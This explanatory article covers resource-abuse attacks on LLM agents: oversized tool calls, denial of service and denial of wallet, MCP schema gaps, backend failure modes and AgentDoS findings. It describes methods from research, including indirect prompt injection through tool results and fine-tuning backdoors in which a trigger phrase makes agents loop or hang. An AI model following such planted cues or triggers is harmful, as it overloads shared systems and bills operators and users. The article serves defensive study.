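# Resource-abuse attacks on LLM agents: tool calls that overload backend systems, and why they are hard to stop

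## What is an oversized tool call, and who pays for it?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool is a function offered by other software that may query a database, search a map, fetch a video or generate an image. A tool call is a request to run that function, written as a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name and a few parameters. The backend does the work, using servers, databases, graphics processors (GPUs) and paid services. A call of a few dozen characters can trigger a few milliseconds of work or several hours of it, and resource-abuse attacks exploit that difference.

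An oversized tool call is a valid call whose parameter values demand far more work than the task needs or the backend can handle. It requires no stolen password or malformed data. An attacker may have manipulated the agent into making the call, or a user may have asked for too much. *AEGIS* (Priya, Taylor and Araujo, 2026), an IBM Research paper on limiting such calls, counts both cases as threats because the backend receives the same request either way.

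### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent for restaurants near home. The host, which is the application that runs the agent and keeps its conversation history, passes the question to the model along with a list of available tools. Many hosts obtain that list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which agents discover and call tools offered by servers. The model picks a restaurant search and writes something like this:

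```json
{
  "name": "search_restaurants",
  "arguments": {
    "near": "Boston",
    "radius_miles": 5,
    "limit": 20
  }
}
```

The model can't contact the restaurant service directly, so the host forwards this text through a client, a small component that talks to exactly one server. On the way, the call may pass through a gateway, which receives every tool call before the tool server does and can refuse it. Companies often put one gateway in front of many tool servers to handle routing, login and access rights in one place. The tool server then checks the arguments, searches its own database or buys the answer from a mapping company, and sends back a list. The host adds the list to the conversation history and gives the longer history to the model, which either answers the user or writes another call.

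Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and a server receives only the context it needs. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means that the restaurant server gets a radius and a limit without the sentence that prompted them, so it cannot compare the size of the search with what the user wanted.

Real tasks often need several such calls. Priya and colleagues give the example of a user who wants restaurants opened since 2020 within 50 miles, capped at 100 results, in a table with pictures of each restaurant's top three dishes at 300 dots per inch. The agent needs three separate servers for locations, text and images. The request contains a time span, a distance, two counts and a resolution, any of which can be increased.

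### What the schema contains

The model can write a well-formed call because the server publishes a definition of each tool. *Tools* (2026), a section of the Model Context Protocol specification, lists the main elements of a definition as a name, a plain-language description and an input schema. The input schema is a machine-readable list of parameters that gives each one a type, such as text or whole number, and marks which are required. Developers can also set a minimum and a maximum for any number, but these limits are optional and the specification's own examples omit them. Its sample addition tool, for instance, accepts any two numbers.

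The definition has no standard field for recording that a call takes two seconds of processor time or that each extra image costs four cents, though a developer can mention in the description that a tool is slow or expensive. Priya and colleagues list the lack of standard cost terms for tool schemas among the gaps in the research literature. A maximum can substitute for a price in simple cases, but it helps less with another of the specification's sample tools, which accepts a database query as free text. The work a query causes depends on the operations it specifies and the size of the tables, so limiting the length of the text doesn't limit the work.

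The model therefore chooses parameter values with little information about what they cost. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026), a study of attacks on agents' budgets, describes this as local cost blindness. The model picks its next step based on the state of the task, while the host tracks total spending. Unless the host shows the model that total, the model favours whatever looks like progress.

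### Changing one number

If only the radius in the restaurant call changes, from 5 to 500, the call still has the right name, all the required parameters and a numeric radius, as the schema specifies. The area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, so the search now covers 10,000 times as much area. The limit of 20 still applies, so the user gets an ordinary-looking list of 20 restaurants, as before. But depending on how the developer built the search, the server may have to find and rank every restaurant in the circle before returning the best 20.

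If the schema had set a maximum of 50, the server could have refused this call. MCP requires servers to validate all inputs and limit the rate of calls, and has done so since its first revision (Model Context Protocol, 2024). If a value is out of range, the server can return an error that helps the model correct it and try again. But the specification leaves it to each developer to set the range, and a server without one has nothing to check the value against. Rate limits don't solve this problem because they count calls, and the 500-mile search is one call, just like the 5-mile search.

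People and gateways could also catch the number. The specification recommends that the host show tool inputs to the user before sending them and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. But a restaurant search hardly looks sensitive, and a user who approves dozens of calls an hour may not check the radius. For gateways, the July 2026 revision lets a server mark parameters in the schema. The client then copies their values into the headers of the web request, where intermediaries can read them without opening the body. This works for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, but not for parameters declared as the general type "number". A gateway must therefore read the body to check a radius that allows decimals.

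### Three kinds of harm

The most familiar harm is denial of service, in which the backend becomes too slow or unavailable for its other users. For example, a heavy search can occupy the database while ordinary searches queue behind it and some time out. These users may have no connection to the agent that made the call.

On a backend that grows with demand, the service may stay up while the bill rises. Causing a victim to be billed for work it did not want is called denial of wallet. The idea is older than LLM agents. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) cites a 2008 piece by Hoff on "economic denial of sustainability" in cloud computing. The current name comes from serverless computing, in which a developer uploads a function and a cloud company runs as many copies as the traffic requires and charges for the running time. *Denial of Wallet*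 (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) was the first academic analysis of the attack. It credits one of the earliest published uses of the phrase to a report on serverless security by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that writes security guidance for developers.

Kelly and colleagues defined a denial-of-wallet attack as "the intentional mass, and continual, invocation of serverless functions", which implies many requests. But their account of billing shows why a single request can matter too. Cloud companies at the time charged per 100 milliseconds and commonly stopped a function after five minutes, so one call that ran for the full five minutes used as many billing units as 3,000 calls that each finished within 100 milliseconds. Kelly and colleagues also described attackers uploading the largest images a function would accept to make it run longer, which is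 very close to an oversized request. They worked from theory and simulation, and nobody had publicly recorded a denial-of-wallet attack when they wrote.

They also noticed that the usual remedies replace one kind of damage with another. A timeout or a limit on calls stops the bill from growing, but once real users run into the same limit, the attacker has achieved denial of service instead. Zhang and colleagues find the same tradeoff in agents. An attack can use up a session's spending budget and interrupt the user's task, but without a budget, the costs continue.

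An oversized tool call can also overload the agent application. The application has to receive whatever the tool returns, hold it in memory and perhaps write it to disk, so an enormous result can exhaust the application's machine even if the tool server handles the call easily. Zhang and colleagues report that AgentDoS, a project that automatically tested agents with generated inputs, found 36 resource-exhaustion vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 open-source agents. That count covers all resource exhaustion, so it is better evidence that agent applications are fragile than that oversized tool calls are the usual cause of failure.

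### Who pays

At least four parties can pay for the 500-mile search. The tool operator runs the restaurant server and pays for its processors and database. If that server buys map data from a third-party provider, the provider may charge the tool operator for each lookup, or absorb the cost under a flat-rate or free plan. The agent operator, the company or person running the host, pays the model's provider for the text that the model processes. A long result can raise that bill repeatedly, because the host may send it to the model again at every later step, and the provider charges each time. The user waits longer, and also pays if the agent runs on the user's own account or a metered subscription.

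An attacker usually pays very little of this cost. In the cases Zhang and colleagues study, the attacker controls only what a remote tool returns and has none of the victim's passwords or keys for the model provider. The victim's host makes the billed calls.

Contracts also determine who has a reason to prevent the harm. A tool operator with a fixed number of servers wants to refuse the 500-mile search, but one that charges by the amount of work may be content to run it and bill the customer. The agent operator would then have the stronger motive to set a limit, though it may know much less about how each parameter affects the cost.

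### Related attacks and how MITRE and OWASP classify them

Two related attacks have similar effects but need different defences. Flooding overwhelms a service with a large number of requests, each of which may take little work to handle, and the natural defence is to limit the rate of calls. Priya and colleagues exclude flooding and study individual requests with excessive values. The other attack prompts the model into very long answers or reasoning, which overloads the hardware that runs the model without involving a tool. A cap on output length addresses this directly, but it doesn't stop an oversized tool call, because the call is short however large the job it requests.

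MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains widely used catalogues of attack techniques, groups all of this under *Cost Harvesting*, which covers attacks that push an AI service beyond its normal load to raise the victim's costs. This differs from hijacking, where the attacker wants the computing power for some other use. The July 2026 release of *ATLAS* (2026), MITRE's catalogue for AI systems, divides Cost Harvesting into three types, including Excessive Queries, which is flooding, and Resource-Intensive Queries, which covers inputs that take a lot of computation to process, such as very long prompts. MITRE notes that a few resource-intensive queries may be harder to detect than a flood.

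The closest match for an oversized tool call is MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption*, in which an adversary coerces an agent into computationally expensive tool calls that waste resources and use up API budgets (an API is the interface through which one program calls another, often for a fee). The adversary might do this by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. The match is imperfect because MITRE's description focuses on unnecessary queries, large numbers of calls and agents that delegate to themselves in loops, and doesn't mention extreme parameter values. It also assumes an adversary, so it excludes users who ask for too much by accident. MITRE added the entry on 30 March 2026 and rates its maturity "Feasible", the lowest of three levels, below "Demonstrated" and "Realized".

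OWASP covers the problem in several entries. Its guide to threats against agents defines Resource Overload, the entry that Priya and colleagues adopt, as an attack on the computing, memory and service capacity of AI systems. The same guide has an entry for Tool Misuse, where an attacker tricks an agent into abusing tools that it has permission to use. An oversized request sent under an attacker's influence fits both entries, because Tool Misuse describes the method and Resource Overload describes the effect. OWASP's suggested remedies for Resource Overload include quotas, monitoring and systems that scale with demand. Scaling keeps the service running, but MITRE lists automatic scaling as one way that such an attack becomes more expensive.

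OWASP's better-known list of the ten main risks for LLM applications uses a broader term, Unbounded Consumption. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defined it around "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", meaning running the model too much, and included stealing a model by copying its behaviour. It was tenth on the 2025 list and appears to be sixth in the new edition, published on 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* both put it sixth, and the latter states that the order is a ranking. OWASP's announcement doesn't print the list, but a contributor quoted there puts excessive agency third, as both outlets do.

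The move from tenth to sixth is somewhat meaningful because this time OWASP checked its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. But the category covers every kind of runaway model use, so we can't infer from the higher rank how often a single oversized tool call was the cause.

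## How does an agent come to send an oversized request?

In normal operation the model writes every tool call, so an extreme value reaches a backend only if the model includes it in a call. The model may do this because a user asked for it, because text it read during the task led it to, or because someone tampered with a tool's description or the model's training. It can also happen without anyone intending harm. The attacks require different kinds of access, and different defences can catch each case.

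### A user asks for it

In the simplest attack, a remote attacker types prompts into an agent's public web interface. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, describes this attack in a setting where the agent and its developers are not malicious and nobody has broken into the machine. The paper presents AgentDoS, the automated testing project from the previous section. The tool searches an agent's source code for operations that use a lot of memory or disk space, has an LLM write prompts that lead the agent to them, and then refines the most promising prompts.

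The agent receives an ordinary request for something its developers built it to do. In the paper's main example, an agent downloads files for literature reviews, and a request for an enormous file looks much like a request for a paper. To refuse, the model would have to judge, without evidence, that the user doesn't need the file. Developers face the same difficulty in setting limits. Luo and colleagues point out that a strict cap could stop a literature review halfway, and find that existing size limits are often incomplete. The agent in their example stopped each download after 30 seconds, which limited a file to about 300 MB, but it never checked how much disk space was left.

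Models tend to resist requests for very long outputs. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models with 125 plain requests of this kind, some for as many as 16,000 words, lines or repetitions. Most models refused or stopped early, and average outputs stayed under 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write text). The paper attributes this limit to fine-tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, because the example answers used there are fairly short. Neither this limit nor a cap on output length protects against oversized tool calls, because the text of the calls is short.

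### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An attacker without access to the chat may still control something the agent reads. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a web page, document or tool result, and the model treats it as an instruction. The attack requires the agent to load that text while working on someone else's task.

Zhang and colleagues study a narrow version in which the attacker controls the results of a remote service that the operator has already connected. The attacker can't change the user's task, the host's prompts, the list of tools or the budget settings, but can see each request to the service and adapt the reply. In the most basic attack, the service returns a plausible page with padding and a cue to make another call.

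The model may follow a cue in a tool result because the host presents tool results as useful material for the task. Legitimate results can also indicate that there is another page to fetch, so a cue to fetch far too much doesn't look unusual. Checking the result against its expected format doesn't solve this, since padded or misleading text can fit the format.

An agent may not follow the instructions in a malicious tool result, and Zhang and colleagues measure whether it does. They list three ways such a result can raise costs: a longer conversation history, longer model output and more turns. They don't list getting the agent to send an extreme value to another tool, but MITRE names prompt injection as a way to push agents into expensive calls.

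### A tampered tool or server

Whoever controls a tool's published definition can describe a huge value as normal or necessary, and the model has little to compare it with. To gain that control, an attacker must either persuade the operator to install a malicious server or alter one the operator already trusts.

Attackers who run a tool server are more likely to target the victim's model bill or a tool on another server, because they gain little by overloading their own. They can target another server's tool because the host can give the model tool definitions from several servers together, so a misleading definition from one server could affect how the model calls a tool on another.

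Published experiments have focused on the cost of running the model. Priya and colleagues cite studies in which malicious tool descriptions, or tools that lead to one another in a loop, greatly increased token use and running time while the answers still looked correct. Descriptions can also mislead without malice. Priya and colleagues also cite measurement studies showing that mismatches between a tool's description and its code can hide resource-heavy behaviour.

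An operator can guard against altered descriptions by approving one version and rejecting later changes. That check wouldn't catch the attack Zhang and colleagues study, in which the service keeps its address, name and description and changes only its results.

### Poisoned training

In 2024, Gao and colleagues showed that an attacker could build the behaviour into the model. The attacker adds examples to the fine-tuning data that pair a trigger phrase with a harmful action. When the finished agent later receives a normal-looking task that contains the phrase, it carries out the action. The task contains no suspicious instruction for a filter or a user to notice.

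The experiments covered three kinds of agent, using Llama 2 and AgentLM models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Coding agents learned to write a program that never ends, operating-system agents to issue a command that waits for more than a day, and shopping agents to keep trying to buy a product whose purchase button didn't work. Poisoned examples made up 1% of the training data for the coding agents and 20% for the others. The agents got stuck in 90% to 100% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. Performance on normal tasks barely changed. The smaller coding model, for example, solved 19.1% of the problems in one benchmark, compared with 19.2% after clean training.

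The waiting command is the closest of these to an oversized request, because it is a single valid command with an extreme value. But the models are small and old, and an outsider would struggle to supply 20% of someone else's training data. The agent attack is more realistic if the attacker trains the model and publishes it for others to download, which is the control Gao and colleagues assume.

### No attacker at all

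A non-malicious task can also lead to an oversized request. If a user asks for "everything nearby", the model has to choose a distance. If the tool has no default limit on results, the model may have to choose a limit too, and a high one lowers the risk of missing something. Widening a search that finds nothing is sensible, but a model that does so repeatedly can go much further than the user wanted. These explanations are plausible, but none of the papers cited here tested vague tasks or missing defaults.

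The evidence on failed calls is better. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with a fixed budget and a price for each tool. The agents often overspent by retrying calls and exploring unproductively.

Agents are also slow to recognise that a task is failing, which gives them a reason to keep making calls. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working without a budget, then replayed each run and asked the same model at each step how much more it would need to spend, or whether the task had become impossible. They tested five frontier models in four settings: a puzzle game, web research, software repair and warehouse management. In all 20 combinations, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible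 more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

When a model did declare the task impossible, stopping the run at that point was still useful. It saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Three attacker models compared

Three of these papers define their attackers precisely enough to compare.

| | Priya and colleagues (AEGIS) | Luo and colleagues (AgentDoS) | Zhang and colleagues (persistent billable state) |
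|---|---|---|---|
| **Who causes the problem** | A compromised agent, or a legitimate user who asks for too much by accident | A remote user of a public interface | Someone who controls a connected service's results |
| **What that party controls** | Parameter values in individual calls | The wording of prompts | The content of results, which can change from call to call |
| **What the paper assumes is sound** | MCP itself | The agent, its developers and its machine | The user's task, the tool descriptions and the host's settings |
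| **Main harm** | Slow or failing tool servers | Exhausted memory or disk space in the agent application | A higher model bill, or an interrupted task |

Priya and colleagues start from an existing bad call and don't specify how the agent was compromised, so their threat model could include hidden instructions, tampered tools or poisoned training. This makes sense for a gateway, which has to evaluate a call without knowing what led to it. Luo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues explain how the attacker gains influence, but they look mainly at harm to the agent application and the cost of running the model. Zhang and colleagues also don't estimate how often attackers gain control of a connected service. None of the three papers traces the whole path from an attacker gaining influence, to the model choosing an extreme value, to the tool server becoming overloaded.

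### Why the model has little reason to hold back

In most of these cases, the model can predict whether a call would help with the task but, as the previous section explained, not how much load it would put on the backend. A wider search or a higher limit makes a complete answer more likely, and the model has no information that counts against choosing one.

The usual ways of testing agents don't correct this. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) note in *EcoAgent-Bench* that the main agent benchmarks primarily measure whether agents complete the task, and that researchers usually report resource use only afterwards. A developer who optimises for such a benchmark has little reason to train the agent to limit its resource use.

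### Do agents spend less when they can see prices?

Agents often stay within a budget when they can see tool prices, but not reliably. Liu and colleagues ran 765 tasks with a budget of 50 units each and random tool prices between 5 and 50. Without price information, GPT-4.1 mini stayed within the budget on 34.5% of tasks and GPT-5 nano on 24.7%. When the prompt included the prices and the amount spent so far, those figures rose to 67.2% and 87.6%. Average spending fell from 102 to 43 units for GPT-4.1 mini and from 146 to 38 for GPT-5 nano. The average price per call fell much less, from about 28 units to 24 for GPT-4.1 mini and 20 for GPT-5 nano. Most of the saving therefore seems to have come from making fewer calls, and less from choosing cheaper tools.

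Models can do better when told to minimise cost. In *CostBench*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave agents travel-planning tasks that several sequences of tools could complete, with all prices visible. GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence in 95.5% of five-step tasks, but in under 75% of the hardest tasks. Its score dropped to about 35% when prices changed partway through. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 60% on the five-step tasks.

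Showing agents a budget can also encourage them to use more of it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes adding a running count of used and remaining tool calls to the agent's context. With a limit of 10 calls per tool, the counter raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on a difficult web-research benchmark from 10.3% to 12.8% and its average cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents per question. This was consistent with the counter's purpose, since the added message also included an instruction to make the best use of resources. The paper also reports a 31.3% cost saving, but that figure compares an agent with the counter and a limit of 10 calls per tool to an agent without the counter and a limit of 100.

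*EcoAgent-Bench* tests whether agents spend more only when a task requires it. Its 304 tasks state a budget and a price for each action, such as 18 units for a local search and 260 for a deep-research tool. On 72 question-answering tasks that cheap searches could solve, Claude Sonnet went over budget 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% of the time. GPT-5.4 spent too little instead. It never used deep research on the 115 tasks that required it, and gave up on 45 of them.

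Wu and colleagues then varied the budget. When they raised it from 90 to 480 units on the 72 easy tasks, all three models used more units on average, and Gemini's use of the unnecessary deep-research tool rose from 1.4% to 19.4% of tasks. On the tasks that did need deep research, GPT-5.4 used the tool only 2.6% of the time, even when the budget was large enough to cover it. A larger budget either led the models to use more than they needed or had little effect on their choices.

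Stating a budget explicitly in the prompt helps limit an agent's tool calls. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) a fictional $10,000 budget for web searches and varied the price per search. When the prompt stated the budget, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still overspent. When the budget was only implicit, every model failed to control its use of searches. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to the explicit budget, while Llama and Mistral models responded only weakly to the price.

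### How often do models accept extreme values?

None of the papers cited here measured how often current models accept extreme parameter values when prompted by a user, hidden text or a tampered description. Priya and colleagues simulated the abuse with requests for 1,000 images each, which tested the server's response, not whether a model would write such a call. Luo and colleagues come closer because their prompts had to work through a model, but their main result is a count of flaws in agents, not how often models comply.

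The price experiments don't settle the question either. In all of them, each tool had a fixed price per call, whatever the parameters, so agents could save money by making fewer calls or picking cheaper tools, but not by choosing smaller values. An agent could do well on all of these tests and still send a 500-mile search to the cheapest tool. The experiments also used older models, and newer, more capable ones may handle prices better.

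## How does a single request overload a backend?

A backend's users share its processors, memory, disk space and database. An oversized request causes harm by taking far more of one of these resources than an ordinary request would, or by holding it far longer. Some shortages end when the request finishes, but others crash the server or last until someone cleans up by hand.

### Running out of workers

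Many servers handle requests with a fixed number of workers, which are threads or processes that each deal with one request at a time. The time a worker spends on a request is the service time. Utilisation is the share of the workers' time that requests take up:

utilisation = (arrival rate × service time) ÷ number of workers

Suppose the restaurant server has 8 workers and receives 20 requests a second, each taking 0.1 seconds to process. The requests keep 20 × 0.1 = 2 workers busy on average, so utilisation is 25%. If eight oversized searches then arrive together and each takes 60 seconds, they occupy all eight workers, and the server can't process any other requests for a minute.

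Meanwhile, 1,200 ordinary requests pile up. Once the workers are free, they can handle 80 requests a second, but 20 new ones arrive every second, so the backlog shrinks by only 60 a second and takes another 20 seconds to clear. The eight searches made up less than 1% of the requests in that minute, so a limit on the number of calls would probably not have caught them.

One such search would do little harm here, because it would occupy one worker and raise the utilisation of the other seven to only 29%. A single call can block the whole server if the server splits it into parts that run on several workers at once, or if the call exhausts something that all the workers need. One 60-second search every 10 seconds can also overload the server, because it keeps six workers busy on average and the ordinary requests need the other two. With no spare capacity, the server can't recover from even a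 brief surge, and the queue keeps growing.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its guide to running large services, works through a similar example. A service with 1,000 workers receives 1,000 requests a second and normally takes 0.1 seconds for each, so only 100 workers are busy. Then 5% of requests stop finishing, and each holds its worker until a 100-second time limit expires. Those requests alone would need 5,000 workers, so the service can handle only 19.6% of its traffic and the rest fails. The example is hypothetical and the cause is missing data, but a request that runs for 100 seconds because of an extreme parameter would hold a worker for just as long.

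Workers also share the server's processors. When the processors are overloaded, every request usually slows down, so more requests are in progress at once and together they use more memory. A very slow server may also fail its health checks, the brief tests a load balancer uses to identify which servers can take traffic. The load balancer then sends the traffic to the remaining servers, which may become overloaded too. The section on parameter caps covers a test in which Priya and colleagues measured how tool servers slow down under load.

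A flaw in AutoGPT, an open-source platform for building and running agents, shows how one user's computation can affect everyone. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33235* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, AutoGPT's text-template feature restricted what an expression could access but not how long it could run. A costly expression could use enough processor time and memory to hang or crash the whole system, and an administrator then had to restore it manually. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.)

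### Running out of memory

If a program uses more memory than its machine or container allows, the system may kill it, and every other request the program was handling fails too. If the client then retries, the load balancer may send the request to another server, which may crash as well. Google uses the term "query of death" for a request whose contents make a server process fail.

Restarted servers can crash again because they immediately receive more traffic than they can handle. In another of Google's examples, a service that could handle 10,000 requests a second starts crashing at 11,000. Reducing traffic to 9,000 probably won't help, because by then most servers are down. If only 10% are healthy, traffic may have to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover.

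A short request can use a lot of memory. OSV's *CVE-2025-32423* (2026) describes a flaw in an AutoGPT component that extracts information from text. With this flaw, 10K of input made the server use 50G of memory. If those figures are kilobytes and gigabytes, the server used about five million bytes of memory for each byte of input. A limit on input length would have needed to be very strict to prevent this.

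The extreme value may be in the data a tool fetches rather than in the tool call. *CVE-2025-32393* (2026), a record published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes an AutoGPT component that reads news feeds. The component fetched and parsed the file at a web address supplied by the user, with no limit on time or memory, so a file with very deeply nested elements could exhaust the server's memory. A gateway that checked the call would not have caught this, because the call contained only an ordinary address.

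### Running out of disk space

An operating system reclaims a program's memory when the program ends, but files stay on disk until something deletes them. A disk can therefore stay full after the attack ends, and it can also fill up slowly.

Of these cases, another AutoGPT flaw is the most similar to the 500-mile search. One component repeated a video as many times as the user chose and wrote the result to disk. According to *CVE-2025-32392 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the component did not limit the number of repetitions, so a single extreme value could produce a video large enough to fill the disk.

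A full disk can stop programs unrelated to the request that filled it. *CVE-2026-33232*, from Croatia's national cybersecurity response team (CERT.hr), describes an AutoGPT download feature that created a temporary file for every request and never deleted it. An attacker could call it repeatedly without logging in. Once the disk was full, the database or other services could fail, and the platform became unavailable to all users.

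Luo and colleagues point out that an attacker can use almost all of an agent's resources, such as disk space, and then stop. The next user's ordinary request exceeds the limit, and that user seems to the maintainer to have caused the failure.

### Waiting for a database lock

Databases use locks to stop two requests from changing the same data at the same time. A request that updates many rows may hold its locks until the whole update finishes, so other requests that need to change those rows have to wait. Each request still occupies a worker while it waits.

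One oversized request can block a server by locking rows that other requests need to change. Suppose an agent means to update tomorrow's bookings but sends a date range of ten years, and the update occupies one of the server's eight workers for a minute. If the server receives 20 ordinary requests a second and one in five needs to change a locked row, four requests get stuck each second, and the other seven workers are all waiting within about two seconds. The processors may be almost idle at this point, so adding more wouldn't help. Google notes that a server whose threads are waiting for locks may also fail its health checks.

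Searches are less likely to cause this problem than updates, because many databases let requests read data while another request is changing it. But a slow search still occupies its worker and a database connection.

### When timeouts make things worse

A timeout limits how long a client waits for an answer. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide based on its engineers' experience, explains that a waiting client holds memory, threads and connections, and that a timeout lets it release them. But the server may keep working on the request after the client has stopped waiting. In one of Google's examples, a client waits 10 seconds, but the overloaded server takes 11 seconds just to move the request from its queue to a worker, so any work it then does on the request is wasted.

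Many clients respond to a timeout by sending the request again. This helps with a brief network fault, but an oversized request will be slow every time. Suppose a search takes 60 seconds, and the client makes three attempts, waiting 10 seconds each time. The user gets no answer, and unless the server stops work on abandoned requests, three workers are each busy for a minute.

Other users' clients retry too. The eight long searches in the first example left 1,200 ordinary requests waiting. If the clients try each of those requests up to three times, the server could receive as many as 3,600. Amazon warns that when timeouts are too short, even a small slowdown can cause a complete outage because every client starts retrying. Such timeouts also make legitimate but slow requests fail every time. With very long timeouts, though, requests that never finish hold their workers for longer.

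Retries multiply when a request passes through several services. In Amazon's example, a call passes through five layers and ends at a database. If each layer tries three times, the database receives 3⁵ = 243 times the normal load. Google's example has three layers with four attempts each, so one user action can cause 64 attempts. These are worst cases in which every layer retries and every attempt fails.

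An agent can add another layer of retries. When a call fails, the host passes the error to the model, which may call the tool again. If the client tries each call three times and the model repeats the call twice, the tool server receives nine requests. In the previous section's spending experiments, agents often retried unproductively.

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends a timeout for every request and advises the sender to cancel any request that exceeds it. For a tool server on the web, the client cancels by closing the connection that carries the response. The server should then stop processing and free its resources, but it may ignore a cancellation notice if the request can't be cancelled. These rules cover only the connection between the client and the tool server. If the tool server has started a database query or ordered work from another company, its developer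 must make sure the cancellation reaches that database or company.

### Jobs that outlast the call

The examples so far involve synchronous calls, in which the client waits while the server does the work. For jobs that take minutes, servers often use asynchronous calls. The server accepts the job, replies within milliseconds and does the work in the background.

The July 2026 version of MCP supports this through an extension called Tasks. According to Model Context Protocol, the server can return a task handle instead of a result if it determines that a request will take a long time. The handle contains an identifier, the job's status, a lifetime and a suggested interval for checking progress. The client then checks the status repeatedly until the job ends.

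Running jobs in the background keeps the workers that receive requests free, but other machines still have to do the work. Suppose a service has four machines for background jobs, and one call asks for 40 videos that take 10 minutes each. The service accepts the call almost instantly, but the four machines need 100 minutes to finish. If they process jobs in order, the next user waits that long even for a ten-second job. The service may still look healthy to anyone who monitors only its response times.

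A timeout on the call doesn't help either. The original request ended when the server returned the handle, so closing the connection no longer cancels the work. The operator needs a limit on the job itself, preferably one that applies before the job enters the queue. If another company runs the jobs, the operator may also owe money for work the user no longer wants.

### How AgentDoS found flaws in real agents

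The AgentDoS project, which Luo and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2026, shows that many of these weaknesses exist in real agent software. The tests covered memory and disk space in the agent application itself, but not processor overload, database locks or separate tool servers.

They classified each resource by when the agent releases it. An agent may discard data after a single turn (one user message and the agent's response), keep it until the chat session ends, or never delete it. The release time determines how an attacker can exhaust the resource. The table also shows how common each type was among the code locations that looked risky and among the vulnerabilities they confirmed.

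| When the agent releases the resource | How an attacker can exhaust it | Share of risky places in the code | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one turn | With a single prompt | 77.3% | 17 |
| When the session ends | With repeated prompts in one session | 14.1% | 5 |
| Never | With repeated prompts across sessions | 8.6% | 14 |

More than half of the 36 vulnerabilities involve data that builds up over several turns. Only 17 exhaust a resource with one prompt, though the agent may repeat an operation many times during that turn. Resources that the agent never releases accounted for a small share of the risky places but 14 of the vulnerabilities.

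The agent that downloads files for literature reviews has a flaw of this last type. It limits each download to 30 seconds and also limits the number of turns in a session, but Luo and colleagues found that it doesn't delete the files when the session ends. An attacker can therefore keep starting new sessions and downloading more files. The time limit allows files of up to roughly 300 MB, and 34 files of that size would fill an empty 10 GB disk. That would take about 17 minutes if each download lasted the full 30 seconds and the next one started immediately.

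*CVE-2025-32422* (2026) describes a similar problem in AutoGPT. The download component had a time limit, but another component could send it an unlimited list of files, one by one. Files of around 100 MB, each small enough to download within the limit, would eventually fill the disk.

Developers often have a reason to keep the data. Luo and colleagues examined 148 places in the code of five well-known agents where data remained after a turn. Among those where the agent never released the data, 37.9% involved tools that saved material such as downloads for later analysis, and the rest served the developers' own purposes, such as logging. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32425* (2026) describes an AutoGPT flaw in which logs had no size limit and could fill the disk as use increased.

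### How the tests worked

After AgentDoS finds the places in an agent's source code that store data, it traces the code to find when the agent releases that data. It then rules out places that user input can't affect or that already have a size limit.

An LLM writes the attack prompts from the related code and the agent's instructions. AgentDoS scores each prompt by how close the agent came to the target code and how much of the resource it used. It measures peak use during the turn if the agent releases the data after one turn, and otherwise measures how much remains in use afterwards. The LLM revises the prompts, first to reach the target code and then to use more of the resource. If the agent stops responding, AgentDoS reports a possible vulnerability.

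AgentDoS identified 2,025 risky places across the 20 agents and reported 36 vulnerabilities, all of which the researchers confirmed by hand. Testing each agent took about six hours and $44 in model fees on average.

The true number of vulnerabilities could be considerably higher. Luo and colleagues also checked a random sample of 103 places that AgentDoS hadn't reported as vulnerable, about 5% of all such places, and found two real vulnerabilities. They calculate that AgentDoS found 36 of the 38 known vulnerabilities, or 94.7%, but this counts only the misses in the sample. If the rest of the code had misses at the same rate, AgentDoS would have missed around 40 vulnerabilities and found only about half of them all. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that 94.7% is too high.

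### Two vulnerabilities in detail

In the first case, an agent with more than 80,000 stars on GitHub can load a list of web pages during one turn. It keeps each page in memory until the turn ends and doesn't check whether it has already loaded the same page. An attacker can ask it to load one large file 1,000 times in a single prompt, and the copies accumulate until the agent runs out of memory and fails.

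The second agent, which has more than 35,000 stars, keeps every tool result in memory until the session ends. An attacker can repeatedly request an entire database table, and the agent stores another copy each time. In many agents, the host sends the growing history back to the model, so the model's context window (the maximum amount of text it can process at once) would eventually stop the attack. This agent sends none of the history by default, so the history can grow until memory runs out. The developers of both agents confirmed the vulnerabilities.

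Large tool results make attacks like these practical. One place in the sample stored only the model's own replies, normally about 2 KB each. Luo and colleagues estimate that exhausting memory with such replies would take more than 24 hours of continuous use.

### Limits of the study

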